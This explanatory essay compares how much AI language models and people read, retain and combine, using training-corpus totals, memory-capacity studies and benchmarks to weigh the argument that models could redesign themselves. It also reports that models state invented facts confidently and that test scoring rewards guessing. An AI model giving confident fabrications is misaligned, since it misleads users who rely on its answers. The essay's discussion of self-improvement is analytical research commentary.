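# How much AI models can read and synthesise compared with people, and whether this lets them redesign themselves

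## What is being compared

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and current models can take in a long novel in a single request. People who compare models with human readers usually start with these quantities. Many then claim that a system that has read everything written about artificial intelligence, and can combine what it has read, could design a better version of itself.

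Suppose a laboratory gives a machine learning specialist and a language model the same hundred research papers and asks each for a better way to train a model. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar experiment that the research group Epoch AI ran that year. The group asked leading models to discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved 15 percent of that method's gain.

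Many shortfalls could produce that number. A model might have forgotten a useful technique, misunderstood a paper or missed a connection between two papers. It might also have understood everything but had no new idea.

### Six capacities of a reader

Volume read is the amount of text a reader has gone through, including anything since forgotten. Knowledge kept is what the reader can still recall or use once the text is gone. A person who reads a novel a week for thirty years has read about 1,500 novels, but may be unable to give the plot of most of them.

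Text held in view is the material a reader can consult while working on an answer. A physician who knows pharmacology thoroughly must still read a new patient's file to know what is in it. If the file is long, the physician may forget the early pages before reaching the last, and knowledge built up over a career does not prevent this.

Understanding a text means grasping what it states and implies well enough to answer questions it doesn't answer directly. Someone can have a text open without understanding it. For example, a clerk looking through a contract might find every clause that mentions termination but be unable to explain what happens if both parties miss the same deadline.

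Synthesis means combining findings from several sources into a conclusion that no single source states. A student might understand each of the hundred papers on the shelf and describe every one correctly, but never notice that a side result in one explains a puzzling failure reported in another. Invention goes further and produces something workable that the sources do not contain even when taken together. A reviewer may establish, by comparing forty papers, that every existing training method breaks down on long tasks for the same reason, and still not have the remedy the laboratory asked for.

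Models can be strong in some of these capacities and weak in others. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, adapted the tests that psychologists use on people and scored models on ten abilities, worth ten points each. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when they wrote, got 10 for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 4 for working memory and 0 for storing new long-term memories. Later models would score differently, but no healthy human reader would score near the top for knowledge and zero for storing new memories. A large context window (the text a model can process at once) can hide this weakness, because the model appears to remember last week's conversation if software puts it back into the window.

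In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) make a further distinction within knowledge kept, between learning and memory. They treat it as a learning problem when a reader recalls old facts but fails to take in a correction, and as a memory problem when the reader takes in the correction but later loses it. They are more doubtful about measuring creativity, because a common definition requires an output to be both novel and of high quality, and quality is often a matter of opinion. The quality of a training method is easier to judge than that of a poem, because researchers can train a model with the method and see whether the model improves.

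AI agents, which are models that work in steps with tools, can fail in separate ways within a single research project. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have a chain of six agents produce a machine learning paper from start to finish. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth produced a paper that a conference for AI-written work accepted. The recurring faults included a tendency to fall back on defaults from the training data and trouble keeping track of long contexts. When an agent falls back on defaults, knowledge kept from training interferes with its use of the text held in view. For example, it may write code for an old version of a program because that version was the most common in its training data, even when the new manual is in view.

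An AI system can have one of the six capacities without having the one before it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, used no data from human games. It played itself millions of times and then defeated the versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the world's best players, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* The program was able to invent without reading anything, in a game whose rules settle at once who has won.

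### How a model reads

Software first splits text into tokens, the units that a model processes. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token in English averages about four characters, and 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. The ratio varies with the language and with how the developer splits text. A capital letter or a preceding space can also change the token. A model therefore doesn't see letters as a person does, and Burnell and colleagues connect this with models' difficulties in spelling.

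The training corpus is the text from which a model learns before people use it. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. During training, the network receives a stretch of text from the corpus and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then calculates the error from the probability given to the token that actually follows. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.20 gives an error of about 1.61, and a probability of 0.25 gives about 1.39. The program adjusts all the weights very slightly to reduce the error, then repeats the process with more text.

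Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody enters facts by hand. A network makes smaller errors when predicting the word after "the capital of Norway is" if its weights encode the answer, and Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls the facts that models can recite a side effect of learning to predict text. Developers then refine the network in post-training, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics problems. The human method in Epoch AI's experiment belongs to this later stage.

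Most current systems keep their weights fixed while people use them. New material reaches the model through its context window, the most text, measured in tokens, that it can process at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* includes the model's response in that text and distinguishes the text from the data the model was trained on.

A model can take in a paper during training or through its context window. Training on the paper makes small changes across the model's weights, and the model may later reproduce the main finding, garble it or retain nothing. If somebody pastes the paper into the context window, the model has the exact text, but only while it stays there.

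Anthropic compares the context window to working memory, the small mental workspace in which people hold a telephone number or the steps of a sum. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) objects that human working memory actively selects, maintains and transforms what matters for the task. A standard context window is mainly a passive store that the model can read but not rearrange. Although the window is many thousands of times larger than a person's working memory, it may be closer to a very large desk, which people also have.

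Anthropic's current Claude models can hold up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. At 8,000 words a paper, the laboratory's shelf contains 800,000 words, or nearly 1.07 million tokens, which is slightly too many to fit. A model without tools can answer only from its weights and whatever somebody has put in its context window. An agent also has tools, which commonly include search, files and a way to run code. Developers call the software that connects the model to these tools scaffolding. The agent can search the shelf, open a dozen papers, write notes to a file, program a small experiment, read the result and try again, so the papers don't all have to fit in its window at once.

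Tools also change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a historical knowledge test on which a system that can search the internet is scored on how well it searches rather than what it remembers. They still recommend testing whole systems, tools included, because people use them that way and developers often don't disclose which parts are the model and which are scaffolding. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that a model seems to gain intelligence when the software around it improves, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator.

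### What makes a human baseline fair

A human baseline is people's score on the same test the models take, under stated conditions of time, tools and expertise. Those conditions can change whether people or models score higher. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions about images to people and to 20 models. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, 13 of the models outscored them. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, only 6 did. Human accuracy rose from 66.9 to 81.0 percent on the same questions. Kang and colleagues also checked 101 reports that introduced tests of this type, and found that 52 gave no human score and only one stated a time limit for the people it tested. Reading papers is a different task from looking at pictures, but a specialist's results after an afternoon of reading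 and after three months would surely differ as much.

The result depends just as much on whether "the human" is one person, one team or everybody available. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports a competition in which about forty strong mathematicians, in eight teams, had four and a half hours to answer 23 very hard mathematics questions. They could use the internet but not generative AI. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model that newer ones have long overtaken, solved 22 percent of the questions. The average team solved 19 percent, but the eight teams combined solved 35 percent, counting every question that at least one team solved.

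Epoch AI considers the 19 percent baseline somewhat too low, because no team had experts in all four of the advanced fields, and the 35 percent baseline too high, because people had eight attempts at each question and the model had one. The model took between 5 and 20 minutes on a problem, while participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one. People would probably have done better in a longer contest.

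Models know more branches of mathematics than any mathematician does, but the organisers wanted to test reasoning, so they picked problems that needed less background or suited the participants' fields. This was fair for their purpose, but it would not suit a comparison of knowledge, because it removes the advantage models get from knowing more.

Tools should match as well. Burnell and colleagues ask that people get the same instructions, response format and external tools as the system. They propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a measure of general ability. For the shelf of papers, the relevant comparison is with specialists, because most adults in such a sample could not do the task. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared a set of AI agents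 with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. Eight hours is short for research, but the paper reports the limit, so readers can take it into account when judging the result.

Prior exposure can spoil a test for either models or people. A model's training data may contain the answers, so Burnell and colleagues want test questions kept private, and Epoch AI chose a training method that its models had not seen. The organisers of the mathematics competition dropped a question after finding that one of the human participants had written it.

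Effort is harder to equalise. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), an early critique of claims that language systems had overtaken people, recommended properly training and paying human participants, since developers put great effort into improving the systems. The way a test is run can also lower a score. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) uses psychology's distinction between performance, what a test records, and competence, the underlying ability. A tired reader on page 300 may perform below competence, and so may a model given a badly worded instruction.

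*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, recommends that developers report human performance statistics and any important differences between the tests given to people and to the model. It also recommends that developers without a human baseline explain why one would be inappropriate or unfeasible.

### The argument from wide reading to self-redesign

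In 1965 the statistician Irving John Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would design better machines, each more capable of further improvement than the last. A Scientific American article written in the winter of 2025–26 connects Good's idea to how much AI models can read. Today's models have trained on more text than any person could read and can work with longer passages at once, so in principle a model could read its own documentation, logs and code and propose changes faster than any team of engineers. The article adds that people still set the goals and decide which changes count as progress.

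Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Models have read far more than any person.
2. They can recall and use what they read.
3. They can combine it at or above the level of experts.
4. Combining existing knowledge is enough to design better AI.

Therefore, models can redesign themselves.

Premise 1 is only about volume. Premise 2 covers both knowledge in the weights and text in the context window, and a model could be strong in one and weak in the other. Premise 3 requires understanding as well as synthesis, and it has no definite meaning until someone specifies which experts are meant and how much time and what tools they have.

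Premise 4 links synthesis to invention, and much depends on the word "enough". Taken literally, it rules out a separate need for research judgement, meaning skill at choosing questions, predicting which experiments will work and interpreting unclear results. It also rules out other bottlenecks. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists limited computing power and the need to collect data from real-world experiments among the possible ones, and reading can't provide more computing power or new experimental data.

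The claim that models can redesign themselves can also be weak or strong. An agent that rewrites its own scaffolding has redesigned part of the system without changing its weights. One that finds a better training method has improved a successor, which people may still have to build, test and approve. Scientific American quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who placed the technology between these possibilities in October 2025: "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". Good imagined a machine that would carry out the whole cycle and repeat it.

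## How much models and people read

The argument that models can redesign themselves starts from the premise that they have read far more than any person. Anyone can check this with simple arithmetic, because psychologists have measured how fast people read and some AI laboratories publish the size of their training data. It is harder to decide which parts of that data should count as reading.

### A lifetime of reading

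*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. The estimate for fiction was 260, because its words tend to be shorter. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute. Education Progress, an education website, puts the upper limit at about 800 with print of the ideal size.

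Skimming is two to four times as fast as ordinary reading, according to *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, a 2016 review of research on speed reading, but readers understand less. Reading speed may be limited by how fast people process language rather than how fast they move their eyes. Listeners still follow recorded speech well at up to 275 words a minute, and *A Lingering Question Addressed* found that the most efficient listening rate is very close to the reading rate. If so, a better screen or a speed-reading app won't make people read much faster.

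Take a keen reader who spends two hours a day on non-fiction for 60 years:

238 words × 120 minutes × 365 days × 60 years ≈ 625 million words

That is about 7,000 books of 90,000 words each. At three-quarters of a word per token, it comes to 0.83 billion tokens.

### What laboratories disclose

Meta trained Llama 2, its 2023 model, on about 2 trillion tokens. A year later, it trained Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). The largest corpus in *synthetic pretraining tracker* (Tramel, 2026), a collection of developers' announcements up to February 2026, is Llama 4 Scout's, at about 40 trillion tokens. Llama 4 Scout is a 2025 model for text and images, so some of those tokens represent images.

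Several developers have since published totals. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of its two new models on 33 trillion tokens. Swiss AI (2026) gives 17 trillion for Apertus 1.5, a model with fully public training data, and *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion for a model that is particularly strong in Korean. The last column below divides each total by the keen reader's 0.83 billion tokens.

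| Model | Year | Training tokens | Reading lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 40 trillion | 48,000 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 2025 | 36 trillion | 43,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 40,000 |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 34,000 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 2026 | 17 trillion | 20,000 |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 15,000 |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI give no such totals for their leading models, and Meta gives none for Muse Spark, which followed Llama 4. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but they only have to tick a size band on the official form. OpenAI ticked the top band, "more than 10 trillion tokens", for GPT-6 Astra (*Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), and Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 5 (*Public Summary of Training Content*, 2026). Maynard found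 Google, xAI and Meta in the same band, along with a small open model with three billion weights (*What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*). The band therefore gives a minimum of about 12,000 lifetimes and no maximum.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the form limits detail to protect trade secrets, but a developer may still write in an exact figure, as Swiss AI did. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports finding a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. Several Chinese companies still give exact totals in their technical reports, which makes their corpora easier to compare than those of the leading American companies. Alibaba has become less open and gives no total for Qwen3.5, the successor to Qwen3. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found that companies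 scored worse than before, although Stanford had made several of its criteria stricter.

### How far the ratio moves

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the newest of the large disclosed corpora, so it makes a reasonable reference point. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Lifetimes to read 33 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| Two hours a day at 238 words a minute for 60 years | 40,000 |
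| Half an hour a day | 158,000 |
| Eight hours a day | 9,900 |
| 175 words a minute | 54,000 |
| 300 words a minute | 31,000 |
| 800 words a minute | 12,000 |

Even someone who read at 800 words a minute for 16 hours a day, every day for 80 years, would need about 1,100 lifetimes.

People also take in language by listening. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that an average person of college age has encountered about 350 million words in total. At that rate, an 80-year-old would have encountered roughly 1.4 billion words, and the corpus would be about 18,000 times as large.

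The amount of text in a token also varies slightly. Motif's software can pack several words into one token, so its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion if counted with other developers' software. The ratio of three words to four tokens applies to English prose, but DeepSeek's corpus also contains program code, mathematics and many other languages. These differences matter much less when comparing a model with a person than when comparing two models, because the gap between model and person is a factor of thousands.

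### Repeated, synthetic and poor text

A corpus total counts the tokens that a model processes in training, which may include repeated text. Tramel's list includes OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens by going through its corpus one and a half times. The corpus therefore held about 4 trillion distinct tokens.

Synthetic text, which other models write, makes a larger difference. It accounts for more than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens used to train Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee. Excluding it would cut that model's reading from about 20,000 lifetimes to 11,000. The French company Pleias generated the entire training corpus for its small model Baguettotron from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. It trained the model on 200 billion tokens, or about four million per article.

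The extra text may well be useful, since a student who does fifty exercises on a chapter usually learns more than one who reads it once. But it covers the same material, so a model trained on it has not read more widely. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists the data for a family of open models, and only about a quarter of it by size is web and question-answering text. Most of the rest is worked reasoning, code tasks, rewrites and similar material. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they use synthetic data but don't state the share.

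Poor text is harder to measure because developers remove much of it before training. DeepSeek filters out web pages that software has produced in bulk from templates, to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models deteriorate after training on other models' output. It also prioritises scientific papers and technical reports, but does not publish how much of the remaining text is worth reading. Even if only a tenth of the 33 trillion tokens were distinct, human-written and of good quality, they would still take a person 4,000 lifetimes to read, and the first premise would hold.

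### How much human text is left

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excluded text too poor for training and allowed for using good text more than once. If trends at the time continued, Epoch AI expected developers to be training on as much text as the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

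DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus is about a ninth of that estimate. Meta's corpus grew almost eightfold between Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the same growth would take DeepSeek's to about 260 trillion tokens, close to the full estimate. None of the totals disclosed in 2026 exceeds Llama 4 Scout's from the year before. Good text may be running short, developers may get more from using their computing power on other stages of training, or the largest corpora may now be secret.

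The developers' filings suggest that some types of text are already scarce. OpenAI generates synthetic examples for languages, subjects and formats in which specialised training data is hard to find, and has experienced professionals create examples of office work. Anthropic lists "acquired physical texts" among its sources. To train Nemotron 3 Nano, the chip company NVIDIA took web pages from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and had a model rephrase them using five prompts. This produced 2.1 trillion new tokens.

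### The scientific literature

Most of a general corpus has little to do with designing AI systems, so the number of research papers is a more relevant measure. Mark Hanson and colleagues, in *The strain on scientific publishing*, counted about 2.8 million articles in the main indexes for 2022. In a 2012 survey by the information researcher Carol Tenopir and colleagues, scientists at American universities estimated that they read about 22 articles a month, or 264 a year. At that rate, a scientist reads roughly one in every 10,000 articles published. The survey counted an article as read if the scientist had gone beyond the title and abstract, so many of those readings were probably partial.

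At 8,000 words an article, a year's output is about 22 billion words, which would take the keen reader more than 2,000 years. The same output is about 30 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus. A large corpus could therefore hold every scientific paper ever written, but it doesn't necessarily include them all, because the crawlers that OpenAI and Anthropic use to collect web pages do not get around paywalls. A paywalled article has to reach the model some other way, such as through a licence or a free copy on the author's website. Machine learning papers are unusually easy to obtain, because most researchers in the field post them free online.

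Researchers pick a few hundred articles from one field and rely on colleagues, reviews and conferences to point out others, so they don't need to read all 2.8 million. At 238 words a minute, a person could read the laboratory's shelf of a hundred papers in 56 hours, or four weeks at two hours a day. The model's ability to read more is therefore of little use for those papers. It would help more with papers that nobody thought to put on the shelf, such as one from statistics or neuroscience that describes the same problem under another name.

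### Whether a huge corpus is a sign of slow learning

The main objection to these comparisons is that they treat the amount a model reads as an achievement, when it may be a weakness. Children become fluent in their first language with a tiny fraction of the data in a model's corpus. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), a reply by linguists to colleagues who see models as useful for their field, contrasts a human language system that grows from minimal input with models that need enormous amounts of data.

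The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, tests this objection by having entrants train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. About 56 percent of the standard corpus is transcribed or scripted speech, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), and about 40 percent comes from sources for children or suitable for them. The organisers want to find cheaper ways to train models and to make experiments on models more informative about people, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). At three-quarters of a word per token, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus is about 250,000 times the 100-million-word limit.

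That ratio overstates the inefficiency, because DeepSeek collected 33 trillion tokens to teach its model much more than grammar. A fluent 13-year-old cannot write software in a dozen programming languages or explain the side effects of a rare drug. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) makes a narrower comparison using Pythia, a set of small open models from 2023. On a grammar test called BLiMP, where guessing scores about 50 percent, a Pythia model with 160 million weights scored 48 percent at the start of training and 74 percent after 300 billion tokens. That is roughly 230 billion words, about 2,300 times the 100 million that a child may have encountered by age 13. But every Pythia model trains on the same fixed amount of text, so the result does not show how little would have been enough. *Reading Without a Reader* presents the comparison with children as a rough illustration.

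Estimates of how many words children hear also vary widely. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) gives at most a few thousand words a day in the first years. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) gives 100,000 to a million words a month, or more than 30,000 a day at the top of the range. Even by the highest estimate, children hear several orders of magnitude fewer words than current models read.

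The second of these studies also compared how vocabulary grows in children and in language models as each receives more language. Children speed up, so the same amount of experience teaches a child more words later in development than earlier. The models gained at a steady proportional rate, even when researchers trained them on speech addressed to children, so simpler, more childlike text does not seem to be enough to produce the acceleration. The study suggests that children may need so much less language than models because they become more efficient at learning from what they hear.

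Defenders of the models often argue that word counts leave out most of what a child learns from. A toddler who hears "cup" can usually see the cup, reach for it and learn what happens when it tips over. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* describes models' knowledge as disembodied for this reason, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* says that comparing tokens with the words people meet in context may be misleading. If children get much of their information from sight and action, they learn less efficiently than their word counts suggest.

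But children born blind also become fluent speakers, so a lot of visual data can't be essential to learning a language. Some models are now trained on visual data too. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on material from more than a million hours of video, partly in the form of captions and transcripts. Watching that much video would take a person about 170 years of waking life. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training a model on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed images and text, in addition to the 15.5 trillion tokens already used in *Kimi K2* (2025). Neither case matches a child's experience, because a viewer can't tip over a cup in a recording, but both make it harder to attribute the whole gap to a lack of images.

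Slow learning from text does not necessarily prevent models from redesigning themselves. A laboratory that wants a better training method may not care whether the model needed a thousand books or a billion to become useful. Models already predict the next word, the task they are trained on, better than people do, and *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) attributes this partly to the amount of text they take in and retain. The inefficiency matters more when little text exists. A promising new training method may appear in a single paper, with one table of results and a few lines of code, so a model cannot compensate for slow learning by reading more about it.

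## What is kept after reading, and how broad the knowledge is

After training, a model has only its weights, not a copy of its training text to consult. The second premise of the argument for self-redesign, that models can recall and use what they have read, therefore depends partly on how much of that text the weights preserve.

### How a fact enters the weights

Training a model on the sentence "The capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou" shifts its weights slightly, so that it gives "Ouagadougou" a higher probability the next time it processes the preceding words. The fact is encoded across many weights, each of which also affects predictions about other subjects, so training on later text partly undoes the change. A fact that occurs once therefore usually fades, while one that recurs in hundreds of documents is reinforced faster than other text erodes it. Larger adjustments would not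 solve the problem, because a single sentence could then damage much of what the model had already learned.

The order in which a text states a fact also affects what a model retains. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. Web pages usually name the celebrity first. A model can generally answer in both directions when the sentence is in its context window, so the difficulty comes from what training stores.

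People can often learn a fact from one exposure. Someone who hears once that a colleague has moved to Oslo may well remember it a year later. A common explanation in neuroscience is that the brain's hippocampus records single events quickly, while the cortex learns general patterns slowly. Training a model resembles the slow process, and a model can use a new fact from its context window only while the text stays there.

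People mostly remember the gist. In a 1967 experiment by the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs, listeners heard a story, then judged whether a test sentence matched one they had heard. When about 80 syllables of the story had followed the original sentence, they could barely detect a change of wording but still noticed a change of meaning. Gist also lasts longer than detail. People who have taken a psychology course forget researchers' names faster than concepts, and their knowledge of general facts and research methods stays about the same for years.

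According to AFT (2015), the American teachers' union, students lost about 28 percent of what they had learned when they had to recall a fact, such as the years of the Gilded Age. When they only had to recognise the right answer, the average loss across 52 experiments was 16 percent. These averages combine short and long delays, and a 40-year-old will have forgotten more school history than a 20-year-old.

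### How much fits in the weights

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how many bits small models can store by training them on text with nothing in it to understand. They drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Every token therefore carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704. Nobody can predict such a sequence without having seen it. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to write the sequences down with the help of the model's predictions, and counted the saving as memory:

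memorised bits = bits in the data − bits still needed with the model's help

If a model's predictions compress a 704-bit sequence to 200 bits, the model has memorised 504 bits of it. Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger sets of sequences until the total number of bits memorised stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits. Across models with 100,000 to 20 million weights, capacity was roughly 3.6 bits per weight (also called a parameter). Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision added no capacity.

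Other experiments give lower figures. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people and estimated a capacity of about 2 bits per weight when each fact came up 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it came up 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a test, based on one by Morris and colleagues, in which models memorised random labels and stored about 0.8 bits per weight. The number of bits per weight is therefore not fixed, but in all these experiments capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

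Applying the highest figure to a large current model gives an idea of how much of its reading it could keep. Take a model with a trillion weights and a corpus of 36 trillion tokens, the size of Qwen3's. At four characters a token, and about one bit of unpredictable information per character of English, the sums are:

1 trillion weights × 3.6 bits = 3.6 trillion bits of storage

36 trillion tokens × 4 characters × 1 bit = 144 trillion bits of text

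3.6 ÷ 144 = 2.5 percent

The model could store at most about 2.5 percent of the corpus exactly, though that is still 900 billion tokens, or about 1,100 lifetimes of reading. At 2 bits per weight the share would be 1.4 percent, and at 0.8 bits about 0.6 percent. These figures extrapolate a long way, because the hypothetical model is 50,000 times as large as the largest one in the capacity experiment. Repeated and synthetic text would make the corpus easier to store than this calculation suggests, but a useful model must also encode grammar, reasoning and programming in the same weights, which leaves less room for exact text.

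Losing the details may be part of how a model learns. When Morris and colleagues moved from training models on random tokens to training them on ordinary web text, the models memorised individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity. With more data, they retained less about each passage and became better at predicting text they had never seen. One theory is that a model without room for each passage has to store what many passages have in common, whereas a person remembers the gist of a single story.

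The same experiments show that a model given the start of a passage can sometimes continue it word for word without having seen it before, so this common test of memory is not conclusive. Models trained on a large enough corpus without duplicates completed passages from that corpus no more often than passages they had never seen. They could complete some of both because much writing is predictable.

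### How much a person keeps

One way to estimate the capacity of human memory is to count the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and assume that each stores a few bits. Estimates of the number of synapses run from 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion. In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle objects that the brain is highly redundant and poorly understood, so one can infer little about memory capacity from the number of synapses. He prefers the approach that the psychologist Thomas Landauer took in 1986.

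Landauer used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took tests minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple-choice, so even a vague memory improved the score. Landauer estimated from the scores how many bits people retained per second of study. At that rate, and allowing for forgetting, a person would retain about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, over a lifetime.

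This estimate extrapolates from laboratory sessions to a whole lifetime, although few people spend their days studying for a test. It also omits memories that the test questions didn't cover and skills such as riding a bicycle. The true figure could easily be several times larger or smaller.

If both estimates are right, the trillion-weight model could store 3,600 times as much as a person after reading 43,000 times as much as the keen reader. Its advantage in knowledge kept would therefore be less than a tenth of its advantage in volume read. A person's billion bits also have to cover faces, songs and the layout of every house they have lived in. The ratio is very rough, because it compares a model's exact record of random tokens with people's ability to pick the right answer.

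### Tests of breadth

Storage capacity does not determine whether the stored material is useful, so researchers also ask models questions without supplying any documents. For several years the standard test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to astronomy. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the best scores as 43.9 percent for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4 percent for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, which makes it very hard to score above 93 percent honestly, and developers have largely stopped reporting results. MMLU's own estimate of expert performance, 89.8 percent, combines the scores of strong candidates in separate professional examinations, and no individual achieved that score across all 57 subjects.

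GPQA Diamond is harder and narrower, with 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling*, Anthropic reported 94.6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, and other leading models score between 91 and 95 percent. David Rein and colleagues, who created the test in 2023, found that people with or working towards a doctorate in the relevant field scored about 65 percent on the larger set of questions from which the 198 come. Highly skilled people from other fields scored 34 percent, even with full use of the web and more than half an hour spent on each question. Guessing would give 25 percent.

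Humanity's Last Exam is much broader. Long Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 with questions from about a thousand specialists in more than a hundred subjects. One question asks for a translation of an inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient Aramaic script, and another is about the tendons attached to a small bone in hummingbirds. The best model at the time scored 8 percent on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

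The first score was low partly because the organisers rejected questions that the leading models of the day could answer. The later score overstates the knowledge stored in the model's weights, because the model could use tools. The exam also tests reasoning, and some of its answers are doubtful. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted the official answer to about 29 percent of the chemistry and biology questions. Even so, a rise from 8 to 74 percent in under two years is very large.

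The exam came without a human baseline, and a fair one is hard to define. Someone who reads Palmyrene would probably answer that question easily and then fail almost everything in algebraic geometry. Organisers could give a hundred specialists the questions in their own fields, but the result would measure the group rather than any one person. A single model now has broader knowledge than any individual. A few dozen exam questions per field are too few to settle whether it also knows more than a specialist within a narrow field.

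### Rare facts and confident errors

Broad tests favour knowledge that many documents repeat. Obscure facts are harder for models because they appear less often and can't be worked out from anything else. A model can use the rules of chemistry to reason about a compound it hasn't seen before, but it has to memorise a minor official's birthday. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) therefore uses the number of such facts a closed model can recall to estimate how many weights it has. The paper also cites a calculation that memorising every fact in Wikidata, the public database that accompanies Wikipedia, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

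People who have forgotten a birthday usually know they have forgotten it and can say so. Models often give a plausible date instead, and they invent references to papers in the same way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues traced such errors partly to pre-training, because learning to predict text gives a model little basis for telling true birthdays from false ones if each appears only once. They showed that if a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

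The other cause is the way people score tests. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Ranked by correct answers alone, the older o4-mini comes first, with 24 percent against 22 percent for GPT-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini answered 75 percent wrongly and declined 1 percent, while GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 26 percent wrongly and declined 52 percent.

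They proposed deducting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points from answering. That is positive only when *p* exceeds 0.9, so a model that is less than 90 percent sure will score better on average by declining.

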